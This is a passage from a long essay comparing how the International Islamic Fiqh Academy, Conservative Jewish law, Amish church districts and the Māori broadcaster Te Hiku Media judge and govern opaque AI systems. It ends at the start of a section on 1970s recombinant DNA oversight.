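The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a body of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a league of 57 mostly Muslim states. Its Council met in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025 and adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which takes up about a page. In the first clause the Council describes AI as a technology of programs and machines that simulate human intelligence, with many benefits and some potential harms. In the second it rules that people may develop and use AI by default, on six conditions:

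1. The system's purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten individuals, society or national security.
6. Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The Council then recommends studying whether the law should grant AI legal personality and holding specialist symposiums. It does not list prohibitions separately, so it forbids a system only by implication, when the system fails a condition. No clause covers who is responsible when something goes wrong.

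An opaque system can meet the sixth condition, because the Council asks for transparency in how people use AI. A clinic could comply by telling patients that a model analyzed their scans and by keeping a record of its output. The conditions about outcomes and insults are harder to meet. No developer can promise that a chatbot will never insult a prophet in a conversation the testers didn't anticipate, so these conditions have the same problem as Geshe Lobsang Monlam's demand for proof of harmlessness. The conditions also don't assign responsibility to anyone, so a programmer, the bank that employs her and the ministry that licenses the bank can each treat the second one as someone else's duty.

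### Presumptions about harm

At the same session the Council adopted a resolution on istishab, the presumption that things stay as they were until evidence shows a change. For example, a man who remembers washing for prayer, but not whether he has since lost his ritual purity, may pray, because he is sure only of the washing. According to the Academy's bulletin, *Academy News* (2025), a jurist who doubts whether something has ceased presumes that it remains, and one who doubts whether it exists at all presumes that it does not.

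Read together with Resolution 258, this favours whoever wants to use a system, because a harm that somebody merely suspects counts as absent. Some campaigners would instead put the burden of proof on the builder. But the Council also requires the jurist to search thoroughly for contrary evidence first. This takes the man at prayer only a moment's thought, but the search has no natural end for a language model, since specialists can study one for years without ruling out a harmful mechanism. The presumption can also lapse sooner than a firm would like. A hospital whose model read X-rays accurately in a trial may presume that it still does, but only until the supplier installs a new version. The new version is evidence of change, so somebody has to run the trial again.

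The Council was more cautious about stunning poultry before slaughter, and postponed a ruling pending further research on whether current methods are compatible with Islamic requirements. It may have started from a different presumption, since many jurists treat meat as forbidden until they know it comes from a lawfully slaughtered animal. An unresolved question would then be enough to prohibit the meat, but not the software. If so, the Council's greater caution reflects that presumption rather than the relative danger of meat and software.

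### Harm, the means to harm, and uncertain bargains

Jurists use maxims, short rules that sum up many older cases, to give a word like "harm" a more definite meaning. One maxim is that harm must be removed. Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues (2026) connect it with the duty to compensate for a loss one has caused. Their paper, *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, reviews the 33 papers on AI that scholars presented in Doha. A related maxim forbids removing one harm by inflicting another just as bad. A clinic may break this second maxim if it switches off a faulty diagnostic model and leaves its patients with no diagnosis.

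This maxim applies mainly once there is a harm to remove. To act earlier, jurists "block the means" by forbidding a lawful act because it leads to an unlawful result. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi held that everybody agrees on some cases. A man must not dig a pit in a public road, and he may plant vines even though somebody will make wine from the grapes. Jurists disagree about the cases in between, largely over how often the harm follows. A program that clones voices is more like the vine if most buyers are patients who have lost their speech, and more like the pit if most are swindlers. A jurist can find out by looking at who uses it, without knowing how it works. Before release, though, it has no users to look at, and a program that could cause a rare catastrophe will resemble the vine until the catastrophe happens, unless the jurist weighs how bad the harm would be as well as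 how likely.

The doctrine most relevant to opacity comes from commercial law. The Prophet Muhammad forbade sales that involve gharar, which jurists understand as excessive uncertainty about what the parties are exchanging. Their stock examples are selling a fish still in the sea or a runaway camel, since the buyer pays now and may get nothing. They tolerate small uncertainties because trade would otherwise stop. A bathhouse may charge everyone the same even though some customers use more water than others, and a person may buy a house without seeing its foundations.

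Resolution 258 does not mention gharar, but a jurist could apply the concept to a contract run by an opaque system. Suppose Samira sells 400 crates of dates to a wholesaler, who grades fruit from photographs with a model that nobody can explain. The model sets the price at 11 dinars a crate, and she signs. She doesn't know why the price is 11 dinars, but it involves no gharar because she knows what she is giving and what she will get, just as she would with a human buyer who didn't explain his offer.

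Now suppose the contract obliges her to deliver the dates and accept whatever price the model sets on arrival. She might get 4,400 dinars or 1,200, and neither she nor the wholesaler can work out which. Many jurists would void that sale. Some allow a sale at the going market price, but both parties can look that up. A fixed price scale would repair the contract, say 12 dinars for first-grade fruit and 8 for second, with an independent grader to settle complaints.

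In this example, the model's opacity matters only if the model sets the terms after the parties are bound, and an outsider can check this by reading the contract. The rule against gharar would help Samira less if the model always offered women a dinar less, because the price would then be certain but unfair. She would have to appeal to the rules on justice and harm instead.

### Who answers for the machine

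Automated trading raises a further difficulty because a contract needs the parties' consent, and a program may buy shares while they are asleep. Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, in *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, allow Islamic financial institutions to use AI as a supporting tool, but keep responsibility for such trades with people or legal entities. The instructions that the client signed beforehand could supply the consent, but they would have to be fairly specific, since an instruction to buy whatever the model selects would bring the uncertainty back.

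According to Ashaari and colleagues, most of the scholars at Doha refuse to treat AI as a legal subject because it lacks ahliyyah, the capacity to bear duties and act on them. Full capacity requires reason, will and awareness, yet Islamic law can recognise a company as a legal person even though it has no awareness. The reviewers reply that a company has human representatives who carry its obligations, whereas an AI system is a technical instrument that depends on people throughout. This is much safer than arguing from awareness, because anyone can check whether a machine has property or a representative without settling the unanswerable question of whether it has experiences.

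Responsibility then goes back to the developer, owner, operator and user, according to how much each controlled the system, what each did and who profited. Classical jurists distinguish a direct act from an indirect cause. If one man digs a pit and another pushes a traveller into it, the man who pushed him is normally liable. When a driverless tractor causes the harm, no person has committed the direct act, so the jurist has to look to the indirect causes, which may include all four parties. Scholars have methods for dividing liability, but the Council did not choose among them.

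In another resolution of the same session, reported in its bulletin, the Council calls its decisions a supreme reference for OIC member states and Muslim communities everywhere, and tells the Sharia boards of Islamic financial institutions to follow them. In practice, a government or national board has to adopt these decisions for them to take effect. For example, in 2009 the Academy ruled against organised tawarruq, in which a bank arranges for a customer to buy a commodity on credit and immediately sell it for cash, an arrangement that closely resembles an interest-bearing loan. But the scholars who advise Malaysia's central bank permit it, and Malaysian banks offer it.

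States also contributed to the background of Resolution 258. The Council cites the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*, which the Saudi government's AI authority and ICESCO, an intergovernmental organisation for education, science and culture, launched in September 2024. Fifty-three ICESCO member countries approved it in March 2025. This gives the charter wide diplomatic backing, but governments are among the bodies most likely to use AI on people who cannot refuse, so a ministry's approval is a poor substitute for asking its claimants.

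### Electricity on the Sabbath

Rabbis have been ruling on the use of electricity on the Sabbath for more than a century, though they have never agreed how to classify it. The Torah forbids labour on the Sabbath, and the early rabbis divided labour into 39 categories, such as kindling, building and writing. Electricity isn't one of them. The old filament bulb was relatively easy to classify, because the filament is glowing metal and Maimonides had already treated heating metal as a form of kindling. Fans and telephones were harder because nothing in them needs to glow.

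Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish, held that closing a circuit on the Sabbath breaks biblical law because it turns lifeless wires into a working thing, which counts as building. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach of Jerusalem disagreed. He argued that people make a circuit in order to open and close it, so closing it is no more building than shutting a door is. Other rabbis compared switching on a current to perfuming a garment, which the early rabbis had forbidden because it creates something new. Auerbach declined to extend that ban to a case the early rabbis had never considered. He found no clear prohibition on using an appliance that gives neither heat nor light, but told people to leave it off anyway because observant Jews customarily did.

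A family could therefore keep the Sabbath without knowing which of them was right. The disagreement mattered in marginal cases, such as that of a woman who was ill, though not in danger, and badly wanted the fan. Her discomfort hardly justifies closing a circuit if that breaks biblical law, but a rabbi has much more room to help her if it breaks only a custom.

Rabbis use the same distinction to settle doubts, deciding those about biblical law strictly and those about rabbinic law leniently. Suppose Miriam has eaten a full meal with bread and can't remember whether she said grace. The Torah commands grace after such a meal, so she says it, perhaps for the second time. If she can't remember whether she said the blessing before eating an apple, which the rabbis instituted, she doesn't say it. A rabbi can apply the rule without learning more about what Miriam did, but he must first decide whether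 the law in question is biblical or rabbinic. The Chazon Ish and Auerbach would have disagreed about that when somebody asked about a fan.

### Nevins on agents, courtyards and donkeys

Rabbi Daniel Nevins applied these older materials to AI for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, which stands between Orthodoxy and Reform. The committee approved his responsum, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, on 19 June 2019 by eighteen votes to none. It describes deep neural networks as thoroughly inscrutable to people, and adds that people don't understand one another's neurons either and still reach mutual understanding.

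Nevins bases his ruling on responsibility on the Jewish law of agency. An agent's act normally counts as the act of the person who sent him, so a man can become betrothed through a messenger. But this rule does not cover wrongdoing. If Dan sends Saul to steal an ox, Saul is the thief, because he should have obeyed God and not Dan. The Talmud's rabbis also discussed courtyards, which can acquire ownerless things for their owners when the things land in them. If the thing belongs to somebody else, Ravina held the courtyard's owner liable because a courtyard has no obligations, and Rav Sama held him liable because it has no choice. Nevins thinks that a machine also has neither obligations nor choice. He writes that punishing a driverless car for murder would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for theft, and he holds the person who set the machine to work liable.

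The descriptions fit less well than they did in 2019. Nevins wrote that machines could not refuse orders within their operating limits, but chatbots now refuse requests every day. If refusing counts as having a choice, Rav Sama's reason no longer applies, and an owner might say that his machine did wrong on its own account. Ravina's reason still applies, because a chatbot owes and owns nothing. As Nevins reads the passage, the Talmud's editor concluded that the two rabbis agreed, and that an agent takes the blame only if it can both refuse the errand and pay for the damage. On that view, the owner would still be responsible for harm a chatbot does, because the chatbot cannot pay.

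An article that Nevins discusses comes close to letting the passenger in a driverless car off. The Chazon Ish had held people liable for cars and motor ploughs that they set going, even after they took their hands off the controls. In 2018 Rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka argued that a driverless car is different, since it acts in ways its user could not have foreseen. They tried several comparisons. With Nevins's courtyard added, the passenger's position looks roughly like this:

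| The car resembles | Because | The passenger |
|---|---|---|
| An ox under the yoke | A person controls it throughout | Is fully responsible |
| A donkey carrying a pack | It walks of its own accord, with some urging | Owes part of the damage or none |
| A flood that somebody released upstream | Other forces intervene before the harm | Is exempt |
| A runner who collides with another in a park | Both accept the ordinary risks of being there | Is exempt unless reckless |
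| A courtyard | It has neither obligations nor choice | Is responsible if he is the one who set it to work |

Sprung and Malka conclude that users should not have to pay for freak accidents. This seems fair for one passenger on one journey, but it makes unpredictability an excuse, and a haulage firm could reduce its liability by buying the least predictable lorries. Nevins recognizes this danger and quotes the Orthodox rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, who warned that a learned thief could plan a perfect robbery using indirect causes and owe nothing. Nevins suggests that rabbis might be lenient about ritual matters between people and God, and stricter about anything that can hurt others. He would hold accountable whoever was most responsible for the particular action, and thinks that some doctrine of shared liability must cover designers, makers, sellers and users, though he does not work one out.

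### Three rulings and a crash

Nevins rules that a Jew should not ask a smart machine to begin or finish forbidden labour during the Sabbath, except for illness or frailty, human dignity, or a religious duty that belongs to the day. Under his ruling, the daughter with the care robot may arrange the soup on Friday, provided such arrangements do not spoil the general character of the Sabbath. She knows what to do, and anyone in the house can see whether she did it, without looking inside the robot.

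Rabbi Pamela Barmash voted for the responsum but preferred another starting point. In *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins* (2019), she points to the commandment in Deuteronomy that servants should rest as their masters do, and to the long and awkward history of Jews relying on non-Jewish help on the Sabbath. She wants guidelines to protect human rest once the machines are sophisticated enough. Her comparison is relevant to the household, where an owner could spend all Saturday giving orders to a machine that does everything.

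Nevins also rules that a robot may help with a religious act, for instance by fetching a prayer book, but may not perform the act in a person's place. He relies on a Talmudic case in which an elephant or a monkey carries food to mark an extended Sabbath boundary. This is valid as long as a qualified person starts the errand and another receives the food. Again the ruling requires little of the machine, since in the Talmudic case the sender only has to watch that the elephant arrives.

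In his remaining and most ambitious ruling, Nevins says that only human beings have the right to make decisions of life and death, and that they must supervise AI systems and authorise lethal actions. Yet he also drafts priorities for a driverless car in an accident. It should avoid danger to everyone, then sacrifice property before people, and if a death is unavoidable it should protect its own occupants. For the last priority he draws on Rabbi Akiva's judgement that when two travellers in the desert have enough water for only one, whoever holds the flask may drink. Nevins lets the machine act without consulting a person when the delay would endanger life. In a car crash it nearly always would, so human beings make the decision only by writing the priorities beforehand.

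Nevins assumes that programmers can design an algorithm to reflect whatever ethical approach they prefer. This assumption runs into serious difficulty with an opaque system, because the developers of a trained network can't write Rabbi Akiva's rule into its weights and know that it will hold in a crash nobody has simulated. They could put the rule in a separate, conventional program that overrides the network, or run ten thousand simulated crashes and publish how often the car broke the rule. A rabbi who wanted to check compliance would need to demand something like this.

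The committee's unanimous vote has limited authority. In Conservative Judaism the local rabbi decides for the congregation, and the committee sometimes approves responsa that contradict each other. Car makers are not obliged to follow its rulings. Nevins observes that governments, even Israel's, rarely enforce halakhic rulings as they do their own laws, and he hopes instead to influence civil law while it is unsettled. In 2023, after large language models arrived, he followed up with *Thinking about AI*, an opinion piece rather than a ruling, in New Jersey Jewish News. In it he admits that the new models surprised even people who had thought about the subject for years.

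### When the experts don't know

In both traditions, experts normally supply the facts and jurists decide the legal consequences. An International Islamic Fiqh Academy resolution on mental illness, for example, leaves psychiatrists to assess how far an illness affects a person's understanding, and a court to decide whether the person has lost legal capacity. An adult is presumed to have full capacity until a competent authority proves otherwise, so the court can rule even when the psychiatrists are unsure. Likewise, an engineer's testimony that nobody knows how a model will behave is useful, because the jurist then knows he must decide by presumption rather than look for a more confident engineer.

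Jewish law requires a sick person to eat on the fast of Yom Kippur if fasting would endanger her life. According to the *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard sixteenth-century code, she eats if two doctors say she needs to, even if a hundred say she doesn't. An uncertain danger to life is enough to override the fast, because fasting by mistake could kill her, which is worse than breaking the fast unnecessarily.

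The rule for the fast can be applied to AI when little is lost by waiting. If two competent engineers consider a toy or an advertising tool deadly, there is a good argument for stopping it. But the rule gives no answer when lives are at risk either way, as when two engineers warn that a hospital's model may miss some cases of sepsis, while the doctors expect it to catch many that they now miss. Somebody then has to compare the dangers, for example by running the model alongside the doctors for three months and counting the cases each missed.

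### When the comparison is wrong

Around 1900 Rabbi Yechiel Michel Epstein, the author of a major legal code, permitted people to switch on electric lights on festivals, when Jews may take a flame from an existing fire but may not start a new one. He thought the fire was already present in the wires. Later authorities rejected the ruling because the wires contain no fire. New discoveries in physics are less likely to undermine Auerbach's comparison of a circuit with a door, because he compared what people do with the two, and people would go on opening and closing circuits whatever a current turned out to be.

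The golem, a man whom a sage makes by mystical means, has become a weaker comparison for AI over time. Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten people needed for certain prayers, and concluded that it could not. In the Talmud's story, an artificial man gives himself away by failing to answer a rabbi, and later writers took speech as a mark of humanity. Machines can now converse, so speech no longer works as a test. Nevins relies instead on the claim that machines cannot appreciate what an act means, accept responsibility, or feel fear, pain or love. His claim about feelings goes beyond what anyone has established, as Leo's did in paragraph 99. He also argues that God gave the commandments to Israel and that a machine is not a party to that covenant, which is a firmer reason, at least for a believing Jew.

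The biblical law of the goring ox suits opaque machines unusually well because it does not require anyone to know why the ox gores, though Nevins only asks whether it might apply. The owner pays half the damage the first time the ox gores. Once the ox has gored repeatedly, which the rabbis set at three times, the owner has been warned and pays in full. A court could treat a delivery robot the same way, by keeping a public record of its accidents and raising the owner's share after the third of the same kind.

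The rabbis, however, had individual animals in mind, and a firm may run the same software in forty thousand robots. If three robots with different owners each injure a pedestrian in the same way, each owner can truthfully say that his robot has hurt only one person. For the rule to serve its original purpose, a court would have to count accidents by software version and warn the company that can correct all the robots.

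## Communities that set their own terms: the Amish and Māori broadcasters

For more than a century, Amish congregations willing to wait have decided about technology roughly by letting a few people use it and seeing what happens. A rabbi who has to answer on Friday afternoon has no time for such a trial and can only estimate what a machine will do. After three years of fieldwork among the Amish, Ems concluded in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that they care little about how a device works and a great deal about what adopting it would do to the people around them. For anyone who judges this way, not understanding how an AI works is a smaller obstacle than it is for a jurist. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, instead built its own AI from recordings that its community controlled.

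### The district and its rules

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, radical Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. They have no national headquarters, and Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that decisions about technology normally fall to the church district, a congregation of about sixteen to twenty households with a bishop, two ministers and a deacon.

Each Amish district has an Ordnung (German for "order"), a body of mostly unwritten rules about dress, leisure and technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, members agree to obey it at baptism, which they usually request between the ages of 17 and 21. Those who later break the promise risk excommunication, and other members may then shun them.

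Members review the Ordnung at a council meeting twice a year, two weeks before communion according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. But all the leaders are men, and the bishop decides what is discussed, so he can hold back a device he dislikes or quietly ignore one he doesn't mind.

The meeting mostly reaffirms old customs, and much of the deciding happens between meetings. Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, says in Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) that people try out a technology first and leaders then determine whether it is acceptable. Nolt adds that where the Ordnung is vague, a member may experiment for months or years until the district either gets used to the new thing or asks him to give it up. The burden of proof is on those who want change, whereas the Fiqh Academy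 presumes that people may develop and use AI. Even so, an Amish builder can often start using a tool before anybody has made the case for it.

Jameson Wetmore, who has studied the Amish for 20 years according to Beside's *How to Navigate New Tech Like the Amish*, says that they also treat the rest of America as an experiment, watching what happens to their neighbours before deciding for themselves. A minister quoted in Peaceful Societies' summary of a 2007 article by Wetmore says his council asks how an invention will "affect us as a people, as a community, as a church". Wetmore finds that the Amish also keep some old technologies, such as the buggy, to set themselves apart from everyone else, a motive that has little to do with harm.

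When the Amish accept a technology, they often restrict how it is powered. Many Amish carpenters run their saws on compressed air from a diesel engine. A minister told Wetmore that nobody had yet worked out how to run a television on an air compressor. With mains electricity, a family could plug in anything, and the district would have to argue about each appliance separately. Some districts now allow inverters, which turn a diesel engine's output into ordinary current for adding machines. These districts have lost part of this protection, because the same current would run a television.

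### The telephone leaves the house

The history of the telephone in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, shows how the method works in practice, including its drawbacks. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, counts fourteen telephone companies that opened there between 1898 and 1912. Farmers also built their own lines, sometimes using the middle wire of a barbed-wire fence. Amish families saw that a telephone was useful for market prices and emergencies, and some put one in the house. It was usually on a party line, which several farms shared and any of them could listen in on.

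Old Order Amish keep few records, so what happened next is known largely from memory. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes one of the few written accounts, by an Old Order man. In about 1910, two women were talking on the telephone about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel reached the church, and the bishops and ministers ruled that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Nolt writes of a series of conflicts over gossip, so this was probably not the only one. The leaders also objected that the telephone was unnecessary, encouraged pride and led to dealings with outsiders. Peaceful Societies (2007) reports that Kraybill thinks they saw it as an interruption to family harmony and a symbol of worldliness, not as a moral wrong in itself.

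Amish families disconnected their telephones but still sometimes needed to call a doctor, so several families would share a booth at the end of a farm lane. There they could make necessary calls without having incoming calls interrupt supper. Later, business owners argued that they needed telephones to earn a living, and many districts let them move one closer to the shop. Some Amish shops still advertise 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, because the owner is beside the telephone then.

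The 1910 rule is hard to improve on as guidance. Families knew what to do, and neighbours could check from the road whether a wire ran to a house. The rule required no knowledge of telephony that the Amish lacked, and it bound people who had promised to accept such rulings. But it did not persuade everyone. About a fifth of the members left at the time of the dispute and formed what became the Beachy Amish, though the Beachys say their unwillingness to practise shunning was the bigger reason.

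People who agree about what a technology does can still disagree about how much it matters. The Old Order Mennonites, who also drive buggies, had the same telephones in the same county as the Amish. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning one and in 1905 forbade members to hold telephone company shares. Two years later, after his most conservative deacon begged him not to split the church, he let lay members telephone if they paid for it and banned telephones only for the clergy. Keeping the church together mattered more to him than keeping telephones out of members' homes.

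### Mobile phones and smartphones

Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, while working on new houses that had no telephone line yet. The phones seemed a small extension of an old permission, and Nolt thinks that most districts would gradually have accepted them if the phones had not changed. But manufacturers added cameras, text messages and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. Amish people associated the internet with television and other things they had long kept out, and a father could now bring it indoors on the phone in his pocket.

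In 2014 parents in Lancaster asked an Amish businessman who had given up his mobile phone to speak to their teenagers. He talked about pornography and compulsive habits, but his main argument was that people cannot consistently make good choices alone, and that a smartphone makes their choices private, so nobody else can help. By this argument, smartphones take away the district's means of judging technology. The district learned about the party line because everyone could hear it, but it has no similar way to learn what a boy reads alone on a screen.

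Some communities responded with new equipment. In one settlement, about a hundred building crews left for work each day and needed to make calls, but several ministers feared that private text messages would lead to affairs. Ems describes the "black-box phone" that resulted, an ordinary desk telephone wired to a device that connects to the mobile network and is powered by a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is deliberately awkward to carry, the crew shares it, and everyone hears the conversation. Other districts told members to exchange their mobile phones for a similar home device that carries calls but no texts or video.

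Ems repeatedly met Amish people who owned mobile phones despite their church's rule against them, including a minister with a Facebook account. She doesn't consider them hypocrites, because families and congregations discuss such choices even when they leave the rule unchanged. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) cites Kraybill's view that the apparent oddities of Amish practice are compromises between keeping a distinct identity and making a living. That is a fair description, but an outsider would find compliance much harder to check now than in 1911, when they could count telephone wires.

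### What the Amish have decided about AI

The Amish have no general ruling on AI so far. The journalist Erik German visited Holmes County, Ohio, for New York Magazine. His article, reposted as QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), reports that the United States has some 2,600 Amish churches, each of which decides for itself. Daniel Wengerd, a minister in one of them, helped decide to ban smartphones and social media and to permit flip phones, e-bikes and internet access through a religious filter. He has also used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife.

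Most of the AI use German found was for business. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication firm, told him that he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in the county have internet access and that fewer than one in ten of those have tried generative AI, according to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. In a settlement of about 40,000 Amish people, that is fewer than 2,000 people who have tried it. Their access is almost entirely at work, so an old boundary between shop and home, drawn before generative AI existed, still limits its use.

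A ban on smartphones does not fully keep AI out, however, because people can reach it through an ordinary phone call. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells the story of Lewis Wengerd, who needed to research an excavator when he had no computer to hand. His church bans smartphones, so he rang ChatGPT on his flip phone. Orthodox Jews have faced the same problem. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* reports that rabbis in New Jersey were alarmed to learn that people could reach AI from phones with no internet connection. In Israel a rabbinical committee can block such numbers, but American rabbis have no equivalent and could only urge people not to call. To keep AI out, an Amish district would have to forbid the service itself and detect calls that sound like any other from across the room.

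In *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (Front Porch Republic, 2026), the historian Dixie Dillon Lane argues that new forms of AI arrive too quickly for anyone to weigh them one at a time. She recommends deciding about whole categories first, as the Amish did when they rejected owning cars before working out when they might ride in one. A school would first decide whether AI belongs in its classrooms at all, then discuss exceptions. This is sensible for a body that can enforce its first decision, but it means deciding before most of the effects are visible, which loses some of what made the Amish method informative.

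### Te Hiku Media and the recordings

Te Hiku Media broadcasts from Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five local iwi, or Māori tribes. Since the early 1990s it has built an archive of Māori speech, much of it from elders who grew up with the language before English displaced it in most homes. New Zealand schools punished earlier generations of children for speaking Māori, which helps explain why such recordings are precious and fluent transcribers are scarce. Te Hiku wanted software that could transcribe the archive.

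To train a speech recogniser, engineers need many short recordings paired with the exact words spoken. In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which groups of Māori speakers read sentences aloud through a website. By its own count, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totalling more than 300 hours of speech. Its engineers used the recordings to train a network with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla, and the first model got about 86 per cent of words right. By 2024 Te Hiku reported 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. A transcript of a five-minute, 600-word interview would have 84 mistakes at 86 per cent accuracy and 48 at 92 per cent. An editor would still have to correct it, but that is much less work than typing out the whole interview.

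Te Hiku's engineers can't fully explain their network, just as Anthropic can't fully explain Claude. This hardly matters for transcription, because any fluent speaker can play the recording, read the transcript and mark the errors. The speakers depended on experts to build the model, but those experts worked for an organisation that belonged to the speakers' own people.

Te Hiku then chose not to publish the recordings for anyone to copy, as many programmers would have done. It thought that this would mainly benefit foreign companies with far more computing power, which might then sell the language back to the people who had supplied it. Instead, it wrote a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. A guardian looks after something for a community, including its future members, but does not own it. Under the licence, an outside organisation has to ask for access, respect Māori values,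 stay within what the speakers agreed to and return any benefit to Māori. The terms are partly vague, since "Māori values" could cover a great deal, but an applicant knows whom to ask and can be refused. Te Hiku also turned down an offer from Lionbridge, an American data company, to pay for recordings.

OpenAI was able to obtain Māori speech without Te Hiku's permission. In September 2022 it released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, more than a thousand of them labelled as Māori. The following January, members of Te Hiku's team publicly asked who had given OpenAI the right to use the language, and compared the practice to the colonial taking of land. Nobody had asked the speakers for permission, and they have no way to remove their voices from the model or correct how it treats their language. A defender of OpenAI could answer that a language has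 no owner and that a free tool that transcribes Māori may help people learn it, but neither point addresses the speakers' lack of consent or control.

### When the decision belongs to somebody else

These judgements were possible because people could try the technology on a small scale, see what it did, and withdraw from it afterwards. They also controlled something the technology depended on, either an electricity supply or an archive.

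AI often affects people who never adopted it. Suppose an Amish district forbids AI, but the nearest hospital buys a model to rank callers for appointments. A member of the district who calls about a pain in her side could then wait nine days because of the model's ranking.

The hospital can run a small trial by using the model at one clinic for three months. This is worth doing, but the decision is the hospital's, and Ruth may be one of the people it tries the model on. Small trials also miss rare harms. If something goes badly wrong for one user in a thousand each year, a district with forty adult members would expect to see one case every twenty-five years. The Amish greatly enlarge the sample by watching their neighbours, but only for harms that neighbours notice and talk about.

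Ruth can't withdraw, except by going without treatment or finding a hospital that doesn't use the model. The Amish could take out their telephones in 1910 because they lived within walking or driving distance of nearly everyone they needed, and because outsiders still dealt with people who had none. Outsiders can stop making that allowance. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* gives the account of a lawyer for two Amish congregations in Mille Lacs County, Minnesota. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he says, the county moved building permits to an online form and for a long time offered no alternative. Some members built without a permit, and one went to jail. The county now accepts paper, for an extra 50 dollars. County officials said they could not comment on ongoing cases, so this is one side of a dispute. No AI was involved, but the case shows how an office can make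 a technology compulsory for people who have refused it, perhaps without anyone intending to. For Ruth to be able to withdraw, the hospital has to keep a nurse who answers the telephone, and callers have to be able to ask for her without paying more or waiting longer.

The effects are also harder to see. The woman on the party line heard the gossip herself. Ruth knows that she waited nine days, but not whether a nurse would have seen her sooner or whether callers with her accent generally wait longer. Finding out requires comparing hundreds of calls, and only the hospital has the records. A district can judge such a system by its effects only if the hospital has to publish waiting times or let an independent inspector in.

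Control of an input that has no easy substitute is the condition that transfers best. Te Hiku can refuse access to its archive, but OpenAI had the web as a substitute. The hospital already holds its patients' records and may not need their consent to use them. But it does need money, and if the county provides it, the county's voters control an input that the hospital cannot get elsewhere. They could make a nurse on the telephone a condition of the grant. Local government gave some citizens a say over other people's laboratory research in the 1970s. Subsidiarity, which Leo XIV invoked against distant technology firms, supports giving Ruth's neighbours a part in this decision, but her church district is too small to make it for the hospital.

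### Members who disagree

A community that governs technology well may still treat some of its members badly. Ems acknowledges that Amish children get relatively little formal education, that the Amish enforce gender roles strictly and that shunning can be devastating. The leaders who banned the telephone in 1910, all of them men, blamed women's gossip. A woman whose husband beats her can call for help at night from a telephone in the house, but much less easily from a booth at the end of the lane.

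If community members are afraid to describe what happens at home, a council that asks how a device affects the community will hear mostly from people who are well served by the existing arrangements. WPXI's *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders* describes a meeting in Holmes County at which Katie Troyer, who is Amish, told more than a hundred others that many victims of sexual abuse suffer in silence, and that church leaders often victimise again those who speak up. Police have arrested one bishop in the region for allegedly failing to report suspected child abuse, and a prosecutor is reviewing the case.

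The Amish have some answers. Women vote, and Nolt has heard of cases in which their opinions decided the outcome. Leaders sometimes lose, as in a dispute over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s, which Ems recounts from an earlier study. Most members wanted the refrigerators, a conservative bishop was forced out, and a minority moved to Michigan. People can also leave, as a fifth of the Lancaster members did around 1910, and nobody is bound before choosing baptism. But a woman who would lose her parents, her friends and perhaps her income is less free to leave than this suggests, and a vote in front of the neighbours is hardly a safe way to complain about one of them.

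Troyer's own answer is more convincing. She has stayed in the church and criticises it from inside. Jasper Hoffman, a former Mennonite who works with Amish women supporting victims, says she isn't trying to get anyone to leave, and that Plain leaders should welcome help from the police. On this view, a district may ban telephones from houses but may not leave a member unable to reach the police, and an outside court has to enforce that limit.

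Te Hiku's licence raises a milder version of the problem. Some Māori speakers might want their language in every commercial assistant as soon as possible, on any terms, so that their grandchildren hear it daily. A guardian who refuses a company on everyone's behalf also refuses for these speakers. They can still record themselves and give those recordings away, which is much easier than leaving an Amish church, but they can't give away the archive's recordings of elders.

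## Citizens and churches on genetic engineering, 1974 to 1982

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on certain genetic experiments until a group of residents had judged whether the experiments endangered the city. In 1980 Protestant, Jewish and Catholic leaders asked the president of the United States to have the morality of genetic engineering examined. Enough time has passed to compare both groups' fears with what happened.

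### What the gene splicers did not know

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one species and join it to the DNA of another, making what they call recombinant DNA. They cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut wherever a particular short sequence occurs, often leaving ends that stick to other ends cut by the same enzyme. A biologist could join an animal gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separate from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the foreign gene each time it divided. Thirty divisions turn one bacterium into about a billion (2³⁰), so a laboratory could have many copies of the gene by the next day.

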